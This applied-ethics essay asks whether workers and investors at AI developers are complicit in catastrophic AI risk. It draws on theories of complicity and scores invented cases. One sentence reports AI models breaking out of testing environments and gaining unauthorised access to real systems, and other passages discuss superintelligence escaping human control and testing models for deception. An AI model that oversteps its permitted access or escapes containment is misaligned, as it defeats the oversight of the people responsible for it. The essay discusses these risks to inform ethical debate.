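# Complicity in risky AI: what workers and investors owe

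## The question and the people it concerns

Complicity in risky AI is the moral responsibility that people may bear for helping to build or finance advanced artificial intelligence that causes or threatens very great harm. It is a topic in applied ethics, and philosophers developed most of its ideas for other cases, such as accomplices to murder, doctors who treat prisoners so that torture can continue, and shoppers who buy factory-farmed meat, the case in which David DeGrazia defended a duty not to support extensive harm. AI is unusual because many of the people helping to build or finance it say openly that it could be catastrophic.

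In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quoted two senior colleagues who agreed with him. One, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. The other, Samuel Marks, works on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. According to *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (TheWrap, 2026), he said developers continue despite the risk because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible companies are in the same race. Marks added that he does safety research at Anthropic in the hope of making the worst outcomes less likely.

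We cannot infer much about how common this belief is from the people who choose to speak out. But Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Signing did not commit anyone to a particular estimate of the danger, though the number of signatures suggests that the worry extends well beyond a few dissenters.

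Hubinger, Marks and the signatories all drew salaries from the companies whose work worried them. Developers also pay their staff partly in shares, so many employees are investors too. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before his shares vested and became his to keep. Do worried employees act wrongly by staying, and do worried shareholders, inside or outside the company, act wrongly by keeping their shares? If the answer depends on circumstances, which ones matter?

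### What AI developers do, and the harm that critics attribute to them

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their engineers gather huge amounts of text, code and images, then use many thousands of specialised chips to adjust the numbers in a network little by little until it predicts this material well. This stage, called pretraining, gives a model most of its general knowledge. Further training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks on its own. Staff then test the model, add safeguards and sell access to it, and the revenue helps pay for a more powerful successor.

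Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful. Safety work is meant to make them less likely to cause harm, although a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Lawyers, recruiters, guards and cooks keep the companies running.

Developing AI also takes capital, because a developer must pay for chips, electricity and salaries long before a model earns anything. An early investor buys new shares from the company, which spends the money. Someone who buys shares on a stock exchange pays the previous owner, and the company receives nothing directly, though a high share price makes it cheaper for the company to raise new money and to pay staff in shares. Google DeepMind belongs to the listed company Alphabet, and other listed companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so an ordinary pension usually includes a small stake in the industry.

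Some of the harm that critics attribute to AI companies has already happened. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) list gender and racial discrimination, child sexual abuse and labour exploitation, and argue that a profit ethos makes such harms easy to overlook. PBS reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

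The feared catastrophe would come from future AI systems. Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the research faster. That process would end in superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. If it pursued aims that nobody intended, people might be unable to stop it. Coxon likewise told CNN that current models could at worst hack into things and damage infrastructure because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity, International Business Times reports in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

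Critics disagree about which of these deserves attention. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but argue that talk of saviours and existential threats distracts from who is answerable for AI. By contrast, in his 2023 working notes *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, the technologist Andy Matuschak judged that society could absorb biased models and cheating students, but worried about change too fast for anyone to manage. Although he did not work for an AI developer, he wanted to design products that use a developer's models, and he saw that a duty to stop might more or less end his career.

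The charge of complicity is open to one objection for present harms and another for catastrophe. Present harms have real victims, but a pretraining researcher may be many steps removed from a stranger's misuse of a chatbot. The researcher is more closely connected to catastrophe, since it would come from the more powerful models they produce, but it may never happen. As far as catastrophe is concerned, the researcher is today helping with at most risk imposition, which means exposing others to a chance of harm whether or not the harm occurs. A worker who thinks extinction is far-fetched still has to answer for the present harms.

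### Principals, accomplices and blame

The columnist MacInnes wrote in *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* that if AI does kill off humanity, the culprits will be the people "promoting, developing and imposing" it. That description covers the executive who orders a training run, the engineer who keeps the chips working, and perhaps the cook who makes the engineer's lunch. Ethics needs to distinguish between these roles. The principal is the agent who carries out a harmful practice, in this case the AI developer. Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to, or taking part in, a wrong whose principal is someone else.

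Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in a summary of their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), distinguish complicity from carrying out a wrong jointly and from involvement that has no causal bearing on it. People who carry out a wrong together are co-principals, and each is fully responsible for it. Involvement with no causal bearing, such as pardoning a wrong after it is completely over, is not complicity. So a founder who votes to train a dangerous system may be a co-principal, while an admirer of the company who neither works for it nor funds it may not be complicit at all.

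In *Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2007) distinguished accomplices from principals by how they affect the world. Both make a difference, he argued, but accomplices make theirs through what the principal does. He was responding to an idea he found in Solzhenitsyn, that a wrong can come into the world through a person who made no difference to it. Gardner denied that anyone can take part in a wrong that way. The dispute matters for AI because many employees and nearly all small shareholders suspect that the company would do the same without them.

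In large organisations, many individuals can contribute to one outcome, which makes it difficult to place blame. This is called the problem of many hands. Tricia Griffin interviewed more than 40 senior people who build AI systems, and she told Maastricht University, for *AI's moral architects*, that they compartmentalise but also recognise that they have ethical agency.

A duty not to contribute would be a pro tanto duty, one with real weight that stronger considerations can outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke. The speaker has a reason to tell it because it is funny and a reason not to because it will embarrass someone, and what he ought to do depends on whether one reason outweighs the other. W. D. Ross built a moral theory on such duties, which he called prima facie duties. The same encyclopedia's *William David Ross*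 (2010) reports that he thought the duty not to harm was weightier than the duty to do good, so that only a much larger good could justify a harm. An employee might therefore have a duty not to support a developer and still be right to stay in her job, because she has a sick husband to insure or because she prevents far more harm than she helps to cause. But if helping with a harm counts as harming, Ross's ranking implies that a slight net benefit would not justify staying.

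*What Is an Excuse?* (Kelly 2018) stresses that whether an act is wrong and whether the person who did it is to blame are separate judgments. An excuse bears on the blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the case of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion, but who may not be blameworthy if she had no reason to expect it. Ignorance does not always excuse, however. *Ignorance and Blame* (Miller 2019) describes a host who unknowingly puts arsenic in a guest's tea. He has an excuse if somebody secretly swapped it for the sugar, but not if he keeps both in unlabelled jars on the same shelf. Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* observes that a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to later harm but may not be blameworthy. A researcher at an AI developer in 2026 will find it harder to plead ignorance, because her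 own colleagues publicly warn of extinction.

### Withdrawing support, preventing harm and breaking the law

A duty not to support harm differs from a duty to prevent it. An engineer who resigns withdraws her support but may prevent nothing. A schoolteacher who campaigns for a law to slow AI development is trying to prevent a harm he may never have supported. Almost everyone already refrains from working for an AI developer without effort. A duty to prevent catastrophe, however, would fall on anyone able to help, and its limits are hard to define.

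An older dispute about doing and allowing harm underlies this question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* traces it. In James Rachels's example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels judged Smith no worse than Jones and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn objected that even if an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting-die are equally bad, doing harm requires much stronger justification than allowing it, because the right not to be harmed is harder to override than the right to be helped.

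Supporting harm doesn't fit neatly into either category. An employee acts, but any harm also depends on other people's decisions, so Quinn's argument applies only to the extent that helping resembles doing. Gardner offers a more practical argument. He thought that wrongs are everybody's concern, whoever commits them, and that failing to stop one can sometimes make a bystander an accomplice. But people generally control their own conduct better than anyone else's, and stepping in tends to be more burdensome and less effective than refusing to help. This is a reason to make the duty to withhold support more demanding than the duty to prevent harm. The two duties can still conflict, as when a safety researcher believes that she can best prevent a catastrophe by working for a company that might cause it.

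Legal liability is distinct from moral complicity. An English statute of 1861, quoted in *Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman 2021), allows courts to try and punish anyone who aids or abets an indictable offence as a principal offender. If training a powerful model breaks no law, a researcher who helps to train it abets no crime, whatever the morality of the work. Courts can also convict a minor helper of the same crime as the principal, whereas moral complicity comes in degrees.

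### Five people

The five people below are invented. Three work for the same AI developer, a San Francisco company that competes to train the most capable models.

Daniel, 31, is a capabilities researcher on the pretraining team. He earns $600,000 a year and has been promised shares worth $2 million on paper, which vest over the next three years. He has $300,000 in savings and no dependants. A rival developer would hire him immediately on similar terms, and a firm that writes software for hospitals has offered him $220,000. He thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill nearly everyone within a decade.

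Ingrid is a safety researcher who designs tests to catch models deceiving their users. She earns $450,000. A government institute would pay her $150,000 for similar work, but she would get later and more limited access to the models. She puts the risk at one in five, twice Daniel's figure, and believes her team lowers it, though she cannot say by how much. She knows the sales staff show her test results to customers.

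Walter cooks in the office canteen for $58,000 a year and health insurance that covers his wife's dialysis. Restaurants nearby pay about $48,000 and offer worse insurance. A hospital kitchen would match his pay and insurance but has no vacancy before spring. Walter can't put a number on the risk, but he has read that some of the people he cooks for think AI could kill everybody, and he supposes they are in a position to know.

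Constance put $500,000 into the company in its second year, when it had eleven employees and needed the money to rent chips. Her stake is now worth about $40 million, which is most of her wealth. The company lets early investors sell twice a year. She could sell and keep the money, sell and give the proceeds to safety research, or hold her shares and use her access to the founders to press for caution. She puts the chance of catastrophe at one in twenty, and thinks it would be higher if a more careless company were ahead.

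Joyce, a 52-year-old school secretary, has $180,000 in a pension. It is invested in an index fund, which buys shares in thousands of listed companies in proportion to their market value. About $18,000 of her money is in companies that train advanced AI or own large stakes in developers. Her pension scheme offers one alternative, a fund that excludes most of those companies and charges 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, which would cost her $720 more in the first year. Joyce regards extinction from AI as science fiction, but she is quite sure of the harm done last term, when some pupils used faked photographs to humiliate a classmate.

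All five might have a duty of non-support, which is a duty to make a reasonable effort not to support practices that cause extensive and unnecessary harm. On the usual proposal, how much effort is reasonable depends on complicity, severity and difficulty. Daniel is more complicit than Walter because he makes the models more powerful himself, while Walter contributes to that only by feeding people like Daniel. Severity is how bad the harm is and, if the harm is only possible, how probable it is. Difficulty is what a person would lose by withdrawing, which for Joyce is $720 a year and for Walter may be his wife's treatment. The greater the complicity and severity, the greater the sacrifice a person must be willing to make. The duty does not require withdrawing if that would take a greater sacrifice.

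## The duty not to support practices that cause extensive harm

Philosophers developed the duty not to support harmful practices in arguments about meat. Even if factory farms treat animals terribly, a shopper who buys a chicken has not hurt it, since it was already dead. Showing that she acts wrongly therefore requires a principle that connects her to the farm. Mylan Engel, Nathan Nobis, James Rachels and David DeGrazia all argued for such principles between 2000 and 2009. These principles have the same implications for most shoppers but can have different implications for people who work for AI developers or invest in them.

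### DeGrazia's rule

DeGrazia (2009), in *Moral Vegetarianism from a Very Broad Basis*, reported that American farmers raised and slaughtered well over 8 billion animals a year, most of them in factory farms. He described a typical laying hen, who cannot fully stretch her wings in her cage and has had part of her beak cut off through sensitive tissue. He concluded that factory farming is indefensible, but thought this did not straightforwardly show what shoppers should do.

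He rejected two simple rules. "Never perform any action that in any way supports cruelty" is too strict, because it would forbid renting DVDs from a company that stocks thousands of films if the makers of one were cruel to animals. A rule against directly causing harm is too lax, because it would excuse someone who pays another person to kick cats to death. He proposed instead that people "make every reasonable effort not to provide financial support" to "institutions or practices" that "cause extensive, unnecessary harm". He admitted that this rule was somewhat vague, and each of its qualifiers needs explaining.

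DeGrazia also thought that what counts as a reasonable effort depends on complicity, severity and difficulty. He was concerned with people's general way of living. He thought someone with good alternatives must generally avoid factory-farm products when she shops, but he left open whether she may eat the cheese at an awkward dinner.

For simplicity, he confined the rule to financial support, noting that animal farming would go out of business if everyone withdrew their money. He said people can also support a practice by eating its products or voicing approval of it, but he did not mention labour.

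DeGrazia gave no threshold for extensive harm. He was sure that factory farms cause it and thought that traditional family farms, which castrate cattle and pigs without anaesthetic and send them to the same kind of death, very probably do too. But he allowed that people could reasonably disagree about family farms, especially about turkeys and chickens that live well and die on the farm.

DeGrazia considered harm unnecessary unless human life or health requires it. Enjoyment, convenience, tradition and jobs are not enough. He accepted that closing factory farms would put people out of work, but replied that this loss would happen once, while the harm to animals would otherwise continue indefinitely. He added that there are moral limits to what people may do to others for profit or employment.

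### Rachels, Engel and Nobis

In *The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism* (2004), Rachels argued that because meat production is cruel, we have a duty to be vegetarian. His argument is attractive because it assumes so little: almost everyone opposes cruelty. Some philosophers objected that opponents of cruelty need only favour less cruel farms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism* quotes Rachels's reply that this objection is too feeble to explain why people resist the argument, but agrees with the critics that the wrongness of producing meat does not by itself imply a duty not to eat it. DeGrazia likewise complained that Rachels had not made his main moral assumption explicit or explained how an institution's wrong becomes an individual's responsibility.

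In *The Immorality of Eating Meat*, Engel (2000) listed beliefs that he thought his readers already held. One is that unnecessary cruelty is wrong and that, other things being equal, people should not support or encourage it. Another is that even a minimally decent person would help to reduce unnecessary suffering if this took very little effort. Engel therefore went beyond DeGrazia's rule by asking people to make the world better as well as to withhold support. Readers who reject his conclusion have to say which of their own beliefs they are giving up.

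Engel also defined "unnecessary" more generously. He counted suffering as necessary if it is the only way to achieve a good that outweighs it, as a painful root canal may be the only way to save a tooth. The good does not have to be life or health. He thought a duty becomes very stringent when people can fulfil it easily and without neglecting another obligation, but he granted that an excessive burden might override it.

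In *Vegetarianism and Virtue*, Nobis (2002) worried that one shopper's choices make no difference to such a large industry, in which case Engel's duty to reduce suffering would not apply to her purchases. He defended a principle that forbids people to profit from very bad practices, or to support them even symbolically, when they could easily avoid doing so. This principle applies whether or not avoiding the practices makes a difference to the animals. Nobis based it on character, arguing that compassionate people who resist injustice tend to do more good over a lifetime, though he conceded that the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

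Nobis's ban on benefiting makes a difference for Constance, the early investor. If she sells and keeps the money, she stops supporting the company, which is all that DeGrazia's rule requires, but she still benefits. If AI development is a very bad practice and she could easily give the money away, Nobis's principle requires her to do so.

Nobis also quoted a narrower version by the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau. It covers only "essentially cruel" practices, and it applies only if an alternative of comparable cost is readily available. Someone buying a leather belt has such an alternative, but Daniel, the capabilities researcher, does not, because the hospital software firm would pay him $380,000 a year less and the rival developer does the same work as his current employer.

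### From a purchase to a job or an investment

DeGrazia's argument about shoppers runs as follows.

1. It is wrong to cause extensive, unnecessary harm.
2. Factory farms cause extensive harm to animals, and the harm is unnecessary wherever people have other nutritious food.
3. People should make every reasonable effort not to give financial support to practices that cause such harm.
4. Anyone who buys factory-farmed meat gives financial support to factory farms.
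5. Most shoppers in rich countries could buy something else with reasonable effort.
6. So most shoppers in rich countries should not routinely buy factory-farmed meat.

The premise that people should withhold support connects the shopper to the farm, and philosophers disagree about what justifies it. One suggestion is that her purchase causes more of the harm, but then a tenant might also do wrong by paying rent to a landlord who spends it on meat. Another is that she benefits from the harm. But people can benefit from harm without doing anything wrong, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a couple who meet in a support group for victims of a terrorist bombing, fall in love and end up happier than before.

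Others propose that the shopper takes part in the wrong, or that buying the meat shows a bad attitude towards the wrong. These proposals avoid condemning the couple. They can also explain why it is wrong to dine at a restaurant whose owner keeps the chef captive, even if the diners' money has no effect because the owner burns the takings and would run the restaurant without customers. But it is hard to say exactly what counts as taking part, or what attitude a purchase shows.

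All four suggestions are easier to apply to Daniel than to a shopper. His work helps produce more powerful models, the company pays him well for it, and he takes part in training them. Staying in the job may also show that he doesn't take his own estimate of the danger seriously enough. Joyce, the school secretary whose pension fund holds AI shares, benefits a little, but her money doesn't go directly to the developers.

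To apply the argument to workers and investors, we have to change several of its premises.

1. It is wrong to cause extensive, unnecessary harm, or to impose a serious and unnecessary risk of it.
2. AI developers cause such harm or impose such a risk.
3. People should make every reasonable effort not to support practices of this kind with their money or their labour.
4. Anyone who works for an AI developer, or invests in one, supports it.
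5. Some of these people could stop with reasonable effort.
6. So those people should stop.

Philosophers do not seem to have applied the principles of DeGrazia, Rachels, Engel or Nobis to people who work for or invest in AI developers. The argument above therefore extends those principles, and its defenders can't rely on the authority of the original arguments.

Other writers have come close to this duty. In *Your Thoughts for a Penny?*, Cath and Keyes describe the AI industry's sponsorship of doctoral students as a cunning investment. They argue that a student does not avoid complicity by criticising the industry, and they call for refusal. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets a "very strong default" against helping with research that makes the most capable systems more powerful. In the online exchange *Utilitarianism would ask*,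 one participant summarised another's view as a presumption that, if taking every action in a set would do more harm than taking none, people should avoid each one unless they have a really good reason. Unlike DeGrazia's rule, neither the default nor the presumption varies with the size of a person's contribution. Fortune reported that, in September 2026, departing employees asked former colleagues to consider whether they wanted to keep working on a technology that could cause catastrophe.

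### What labour and capital change

DeGrazia concentrates on money because factory farms would close if everyone stopped paying for their products. This reason applies to some kinds of labour too. AI development would stop if every researcher resigned, though it would continue if every cook did. So the case for extending the rule to Daniel is stronger than the case for extending it to Walter, who cooks in the canteen.

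Daniel also contributes far more than a shopper does. In one of DeGrazia's examples, a meat-eater eats ten chickens a year from an industry that kills billions. Daniel spends his working life on the models themselves, so he is more like an engineer who designs hen cages than someone who buys eggs. The developer offers him $600,000 a year because it expects his work to be worth more than that, so he supports the company even though it pays him, whereas a shopper pays the farm.

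Constance's investment needs no extension on this point, because money paid straight to a young company is financial support in the plainest sense.

A job is harder to give up than meat. Engel could suggest minestrone instead of chicken soup, but Daniel would lose $380,000 a year and his unvested shares, and Walter might lose the insurance that pays for his wife's dialysis. Engel's most stringent duty and Nobis's principle both concern harms that people can easily avoid, so neither clearly requires Daniel to resign. DeGrazia's rule may require it, because a reasonable effort can still be hard. DeGrazia's rule is therefore the most demanding of these principles for employees of AI developers, even though Nobis's is broader in forbidding benefit and symbolic support.

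The weakest part of the extension is the claim that AI developers cause extensive, unnecessary harm. Factory farms clearly hurt animals, but AI has not killed everyone and may never do so. People can still do wrong by taking risks, so this does not defeat the argument. Bradley and Saad (2025) assume as much in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* when they say that someone can wrong others by taking undue risks that happen to turn out well. But a defender of the argument has to show that the risk is serious, whereas DeGrazia could simply describe a factory-farmed hen. The harms that have already happened, such as the faked photographs at Joyce's school, are certain but much smaller.

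AI also brings benefits that meat does not. If it leads to cures for common cancers, it will serve human life and health, which is DeGrazia's own standard and one that eating meat does not meet. His reply about jobs is also less convincing when applied to AI. Closing the farms would eliminate jobs once, but ending AI development would mean forgoing its benefits every year.

A large benefit does not make every risk necessary. A root canal is necessary only if no less painful treatment would save the tooth, and the same test applies to AI. If slower and more careful companies could find the same cures a few years later, the extra danger of hurrying would be unnecessary, although people who would die of cancer during the delay might disagree. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said it was risky to race towards recursive self-improvement, and Fortune reports that he favoured both voluntary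 steps to slow down and binding rules for all the companies. If he is right that the companies could slow down together, at least some of the danger is unnecessary.

A developer can answer that slowing down alone would be worse, because less responsible rivals would take the lead. Bradley and Saad consider a similar defence from an imaginary company that mistreats Emma, a digital mind modelled on the human brain. They point out that the defence is self-fulfilling, because if every company acts on the fear of a race, together they create one. They do not think this settles the matter, and the objection is weaker against a single employee, who cannot end the race by resigning. Even so, because companies' own choices create the race, a company cannot treat it as a given that makes its risks necessary.

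Bradley and Saad's main concern would make the case of AI much more like that of meat. If future AI systems have interests that matter morally, making them safe could involve deceiving, confining and destroying them. Harm would then be part of making the product, as it is on a farm, rather than a possible accident. Ingrid, the safety researcher, might be closer to the harm than Daniel, because testing a model for deception may require deceiving it. Bradley and Saad think that even a 1 percent chance that Emma has interests like ours would mean that treating her this way requires a justification.

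People who accept the argument must also decide which practice to stop supporting. Rachels dismissed the idea that opponents of cruelty need only favour kinder farms, but the parallel idea about AI is harder to dismiss because many critics want more careful development, not an end to AI. DeGrazia's confident conclusion covered only factory farms, so a shopper could follow it by buying from a family farm. An engineer could likewise move to a more careful developer if there were one, though Constance thinks she already works for the more careful company.

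### Does the principle condemn too much?

Most industries do serious harm. Cars kill people on the roads, power stations pollute the air, and brewers sell a drink that ruins some of their customers' lives. If a duty not to support harmful practices applies to work and investment, it may rule out nearly every job and every pension.

Walter's canteen probably serves chicken from factory farms, so once the principle covers labour, it counts against his job even if AI turns out to be harmless. The hospital kitchen he hopes to join in the spring probably serves the same chicken. Joyce could move her pension out of AI and still own shares in oil companies, arms manufacturers and meat processors. Even growing vegetables causes harm. Farmers kill many animals with tractors and pesticides, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an estimate that broccoli produces more carbon dioxide per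 thousand calories than pork.

Defenders of the principle can reply that it forbids supporting only unnecessary harm. How much this helps depends on what "unnecessary" means. If harm is necessary only when life or health requires it, as DeGrazia held, then the principle permits supporting hospitals and wheat farms, but not brewers or airlines that fly tourists to the beach, provided that the harm they do is extensive. On Engel's definition, supporting an airline is acceptable if the value of travel outweighs the harm and there is no less harmful way to provide it. But an AI developer can then defend itself by pointing to its own expected benefits. The encyclopedia warns that similar reasoning, which defends eating meat as a great cultural good, could excuse all sorts of awful practices.

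The word "reasonable" does more to limit the principle. DeGrazia's customer may go on renting DVDs because her money contributes almost nothing to the one cruel production. Walter does not have to move to a kitchen without chicken if no such kitchen would insure his wife, and Joyce does not have to investigate thousands of companies. Since nobody can withdraw from every harmful practice, it makes sense to start where the harm is greatest, the contribution is largest and leaving requires the least sacrifice. Daniel's position is therefore weaker than the objection suggests. He can say that the hospital software firm does some harm too, but by his own estimate his present employer belongs to an industry with a 10 percent chance of killing nearly everyone.

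With this reply, the principle settles few hard cases by itself. People who accept it can still disagree about whether Daniel should resign, because they disagree about how much effort is reasonable. Some philosophers would rather keep a demanding principle and admit that people cannot fully live by it. According to the encyclopedia, Lori Gruen and Robert Jones take this view of some arguments against using animals, treating the life they describe as something to aspire to. But DeGrazia meant his rule as a duty that ordinary shoppers could fulfil at the stores they already used. As a duty, it requires Daniel to leave his job if leaving is a reasonable effort, whereas a mere aspiration would let him stay and regret it.

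## What complicity is and how it comes in degrees

Daniel trains the models and Walter makes his lunch. Most people would say that Daniel is more complicit in whatever wrong their employer does, but philosophers disagree about why, and about whether Walter is complicit at all. Some think an accomplice must contribute causally to the wrong, while others think it is enough to take part in it intentionally. Which view is right affects what the duty of non-support requires of Daniel and Walter, since it demands more of people who are more complicit.

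Nobody can be an accomplice unless somebody else does wrong. To compare the five people, suppose that the San Francisco developer acts wrongly by exposing everyone to a serious and unnecessary risk of death, even if nobody is harmed. Suppose also that a company in Joyce's pension fund owns part of the developer.

### Must an accomplice make a difference?

Gardner thinks accomplices must affect what the principal does, so on his view someone who tries to help and fails is not an accomplice, just as someone who tries to kill and fails is not a murderer. Help that works but wasn't needed is more puzzling. Suppose a man lends tools to a burglar, who uses them but could have broken in without them. Gardner thinks the lender is complicit, because he has added to the world a burglary to which he contributed. He may also have prevented a burglary that would have gone ahead without his tools, but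 Gardner denies that the two cancel out.

In *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Katz (2023) also distinguishes contributing to an outcome from making a difference to it. If a measure needs three votes to pass and four people vote for it, no single vote is necessary, but each voter still helps to pass it. Daniel can likewise contribute to a new model even if his colleagues would have finished it without him.

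In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) thinks this stretches the idea of a cause too far. An accomplice who gives a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one changes the murder in a sense, but the shirt does nothing to bring about the death. Kutz concludes that people can be complicit in a crime without having any effect on it. His main concern is the US government lawyers who wrote memos defending harsh interrogation after the September 11 attacks. He thinks much of the abuse would probably have happened even if they had refused to approve it, but he does not think this clears them.

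Kutz set out the idea behind this view in an earlier book. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, quotes his principle that people are accountable for a wrong in which they intentionally participate, "independently of the actual difference" they make. Kutz's example was the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which each bomber crew made little difference to the destruction, but airmen felt accountable for what they had done together. As Katz explains the view, people act together when they have roughly the same goal in mind and each does something meant to contribute to it, even if they don't want to achieve it. An airman who hates the raid but flies because he fears a dishonourable discharge still takes part.

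The two views lead to different conclusions about a variation on a 1987 New Zealand case. Larkin overheard some men at a party talking about robbing a liquor store. Without telling them, he went to stand guard outside, planning to shout a warning if the police came. An appeal court found that he had arrived after the burglary was over, and convicted him only as an accessory after the fact. Kutz asks us to imagine that he had arrived in time. The burglars don't know he is there and he never warns them, so the burglary goes exactly as it would have without him. Kutz thinks Larkin would still be an accomplice. On Gardner's account he would not, because he didn't actually help the burglars.

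A defender of the causal view might say that Larkin contributed by making the burglary more likely to succeed. An Alabama court reasoned this way in 1894 about a judge named Tally. Tally's brothers-in-law meant to kill a man, and Tally sent a telegram to stop a warning from reaching him. The court held that a helper is guilty if he deprives the victim of "a single chance of life", even if nobody can show that the victim would have taken it. Kutz agrees that Tally was an accomplice, but denies that removing a chance the victim might never have used counts as causing his death.

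Lepora and Goodin's view is close to the Alabama court's. They require a causal contribution, but they count acts that could have turned out to be necessary. Reagle illustrates this with a back-up assassin, whose presence would have mattered if the main assassin had missed. Larkin would probably be complicit on their account too if he had arrived in time. Kutz says that complicity requires potential causation, so his view is closer to Lepora and Goodin's than his title suggests. Gardner's view is stricter than any of these.

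This disagreement matters less for employees than it seems, because companies seldom pay for help that nobody relies on. Suppose an engineer is on call all weekend in case a training run crashes, but it doesn't. Her position resembles Larkin's, except that her managers know about her and may have started the run because she was available. So she has probably contributed even by Gardner's standard.

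Kutz's account also seems to spread responsibility too widely, because it makes people who act together answer for what each of them does in pursuit of the shared goal. Lawford-Smith imagines Manu, who shouts at some picnickers, kicks their plates and spits in their salad to clear a park for his workmates' rugby game. On Kutz's account, the workmates would share responsibility for the spitting. Likewise, Walter would share responsibility if one of the company's salesmen bribed an official to buy its models. Lawford-Smith grants that Kutz could drop this part of the account and still hold Manu responsible for the game. A deeper objection comes from a debate about soldiers, in which Jensen (2020) argues that intending to take part is not enough to make people liable if their intention has no effect.

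### Does complicity add anything to causing harm?

If accomplices must contribute causally, one could argue that we should drop the idea of complicity and ask only how much harm each person causes. On this view, we might treat a woman who pays a hitman as a killer, because she brings about a death. We might also ask how much Daniel adds to the danger, regardless of the company that stands between him and the victims.

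*Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action* supports part of this objection. It compares a case in which a man called Stringer shoots and kills another man, Mouzone, with one in which Stringer brings about the death through Omar, who kills Mouzone of his own free will. The paper argues that Omar's free choice does not in itself make Stringer any less to blame.

Gardner accepts that a woman who hires a hitman causes a death, but he denies that she kills anyone. He argues that some wrongs, including killing, torturing and enslaving, cannot be committed through another wrongdoer. If a father goes away for a month and leaves his toddler locked in the house without food, he kills her. If he fails to stop someone else from poisoning her, the poisoner kills her and the father is at most complicit. Calling the woman who hired the hitman a killer would ignore his choice to pull the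 trigger. In Gardner's view, we answer directly for our own acts, and for other people's acts only insofar as we contribute to them.

These positions are compatible. The customer may be just as much to blame as the hitman, but for something different. Daniel therefore can't excuse himself by saying that his managers decide what to release. His managers also don't become less responsible because he helped them, since blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them.

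Katz gives reasons to care about complicity apart from its effects. In one example, Carla considers buying a dress from a huge retailer, knowing that enslaved children make the dresses. Her purchase would hardly affect the children, but it might show disregard for them, and it might conflict with her belief that slavery is terrible. Katz thinks such disrespect is more like an offence than a clear moral wrong. People who care only about outcomes will find little use for these reasons and will want to know what would happen if Daniel left and somebody else took his job.

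### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Lepora and Goodin give the most detailed account of how complicity varies in degree. Lawford-Smith quotes their view that blame for an act of complicity depends on four things: how bad the principal's wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for contributing to it, how large the contribution is, and how far the accomplice shares the principal's purposes.

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

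CB is blameworthiness for complicity, RF is responsibility, BF is the badness of the wrong, CF is contribution and SP is shared purpose.

Responsibility depends on three things: whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, whether she knew that she was contributing, and whether she knew that the principal was doing wrong. Not knowing also counts toward responsibility if she could and should have known. If any of the three is entirely missing, she bears no responsibility and deserves no blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a lot to the robbery, but nobody should blame him.

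Contribution has six parts. Centrality is how much the act contributes and how likely it is to be essential. Proximity is how close the act is to the wrong in the chain of causes; firing a rifle is closer to a murder than buying the rifle. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the contribution. Temporality, as Lawford-Smith explains it, is whether the act is a single event or part of a repeated pattern. The planning role is whether the accomplice helps to make the plan or only follows it. Responsiveness is how much the accomplice and the principal adjust to each other's actions. Lepora and Goodin suggest taking a weighted average of the six.

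Shared purpose depends on how far the accomplice's aims overlap with the main wrongdoer's, how strongly she holds those shared aims, and how much they guide what she does. An accomplice who disapproves of the wrong is less to blame than one who approves, but she is still to blame.

To see how the formula works, we can score Daniel and Walter. Lawford-Smith reports that Lepora and Goodin score contribution from 0 to 100, but we use Reagle's scale from 0 to 1 because it is simpler. The scores below are invented, and a reader might reasonably choose others. For reversibility, a higher score means the contribution is harder to undo.

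| Contribution | Daniel | Walter |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Proximity | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Reversibility | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Temporality | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Planning role | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Responsiveness | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Daniel works voluntarily and knows what his work contributes, so he scores 1 on both. He has some doubt about whether his company is acting wrongly, so he scores 0.8 for knowing that it is. Multiplying the three scores gives a responsibility of 0.8. Walter scores 0.5 for voluntariness, because his wife might lose her treatment if he left, 0.8 for knowing that he contributes, and 0.5 for knowing that the company does wrong. His responsibility is 0.2.

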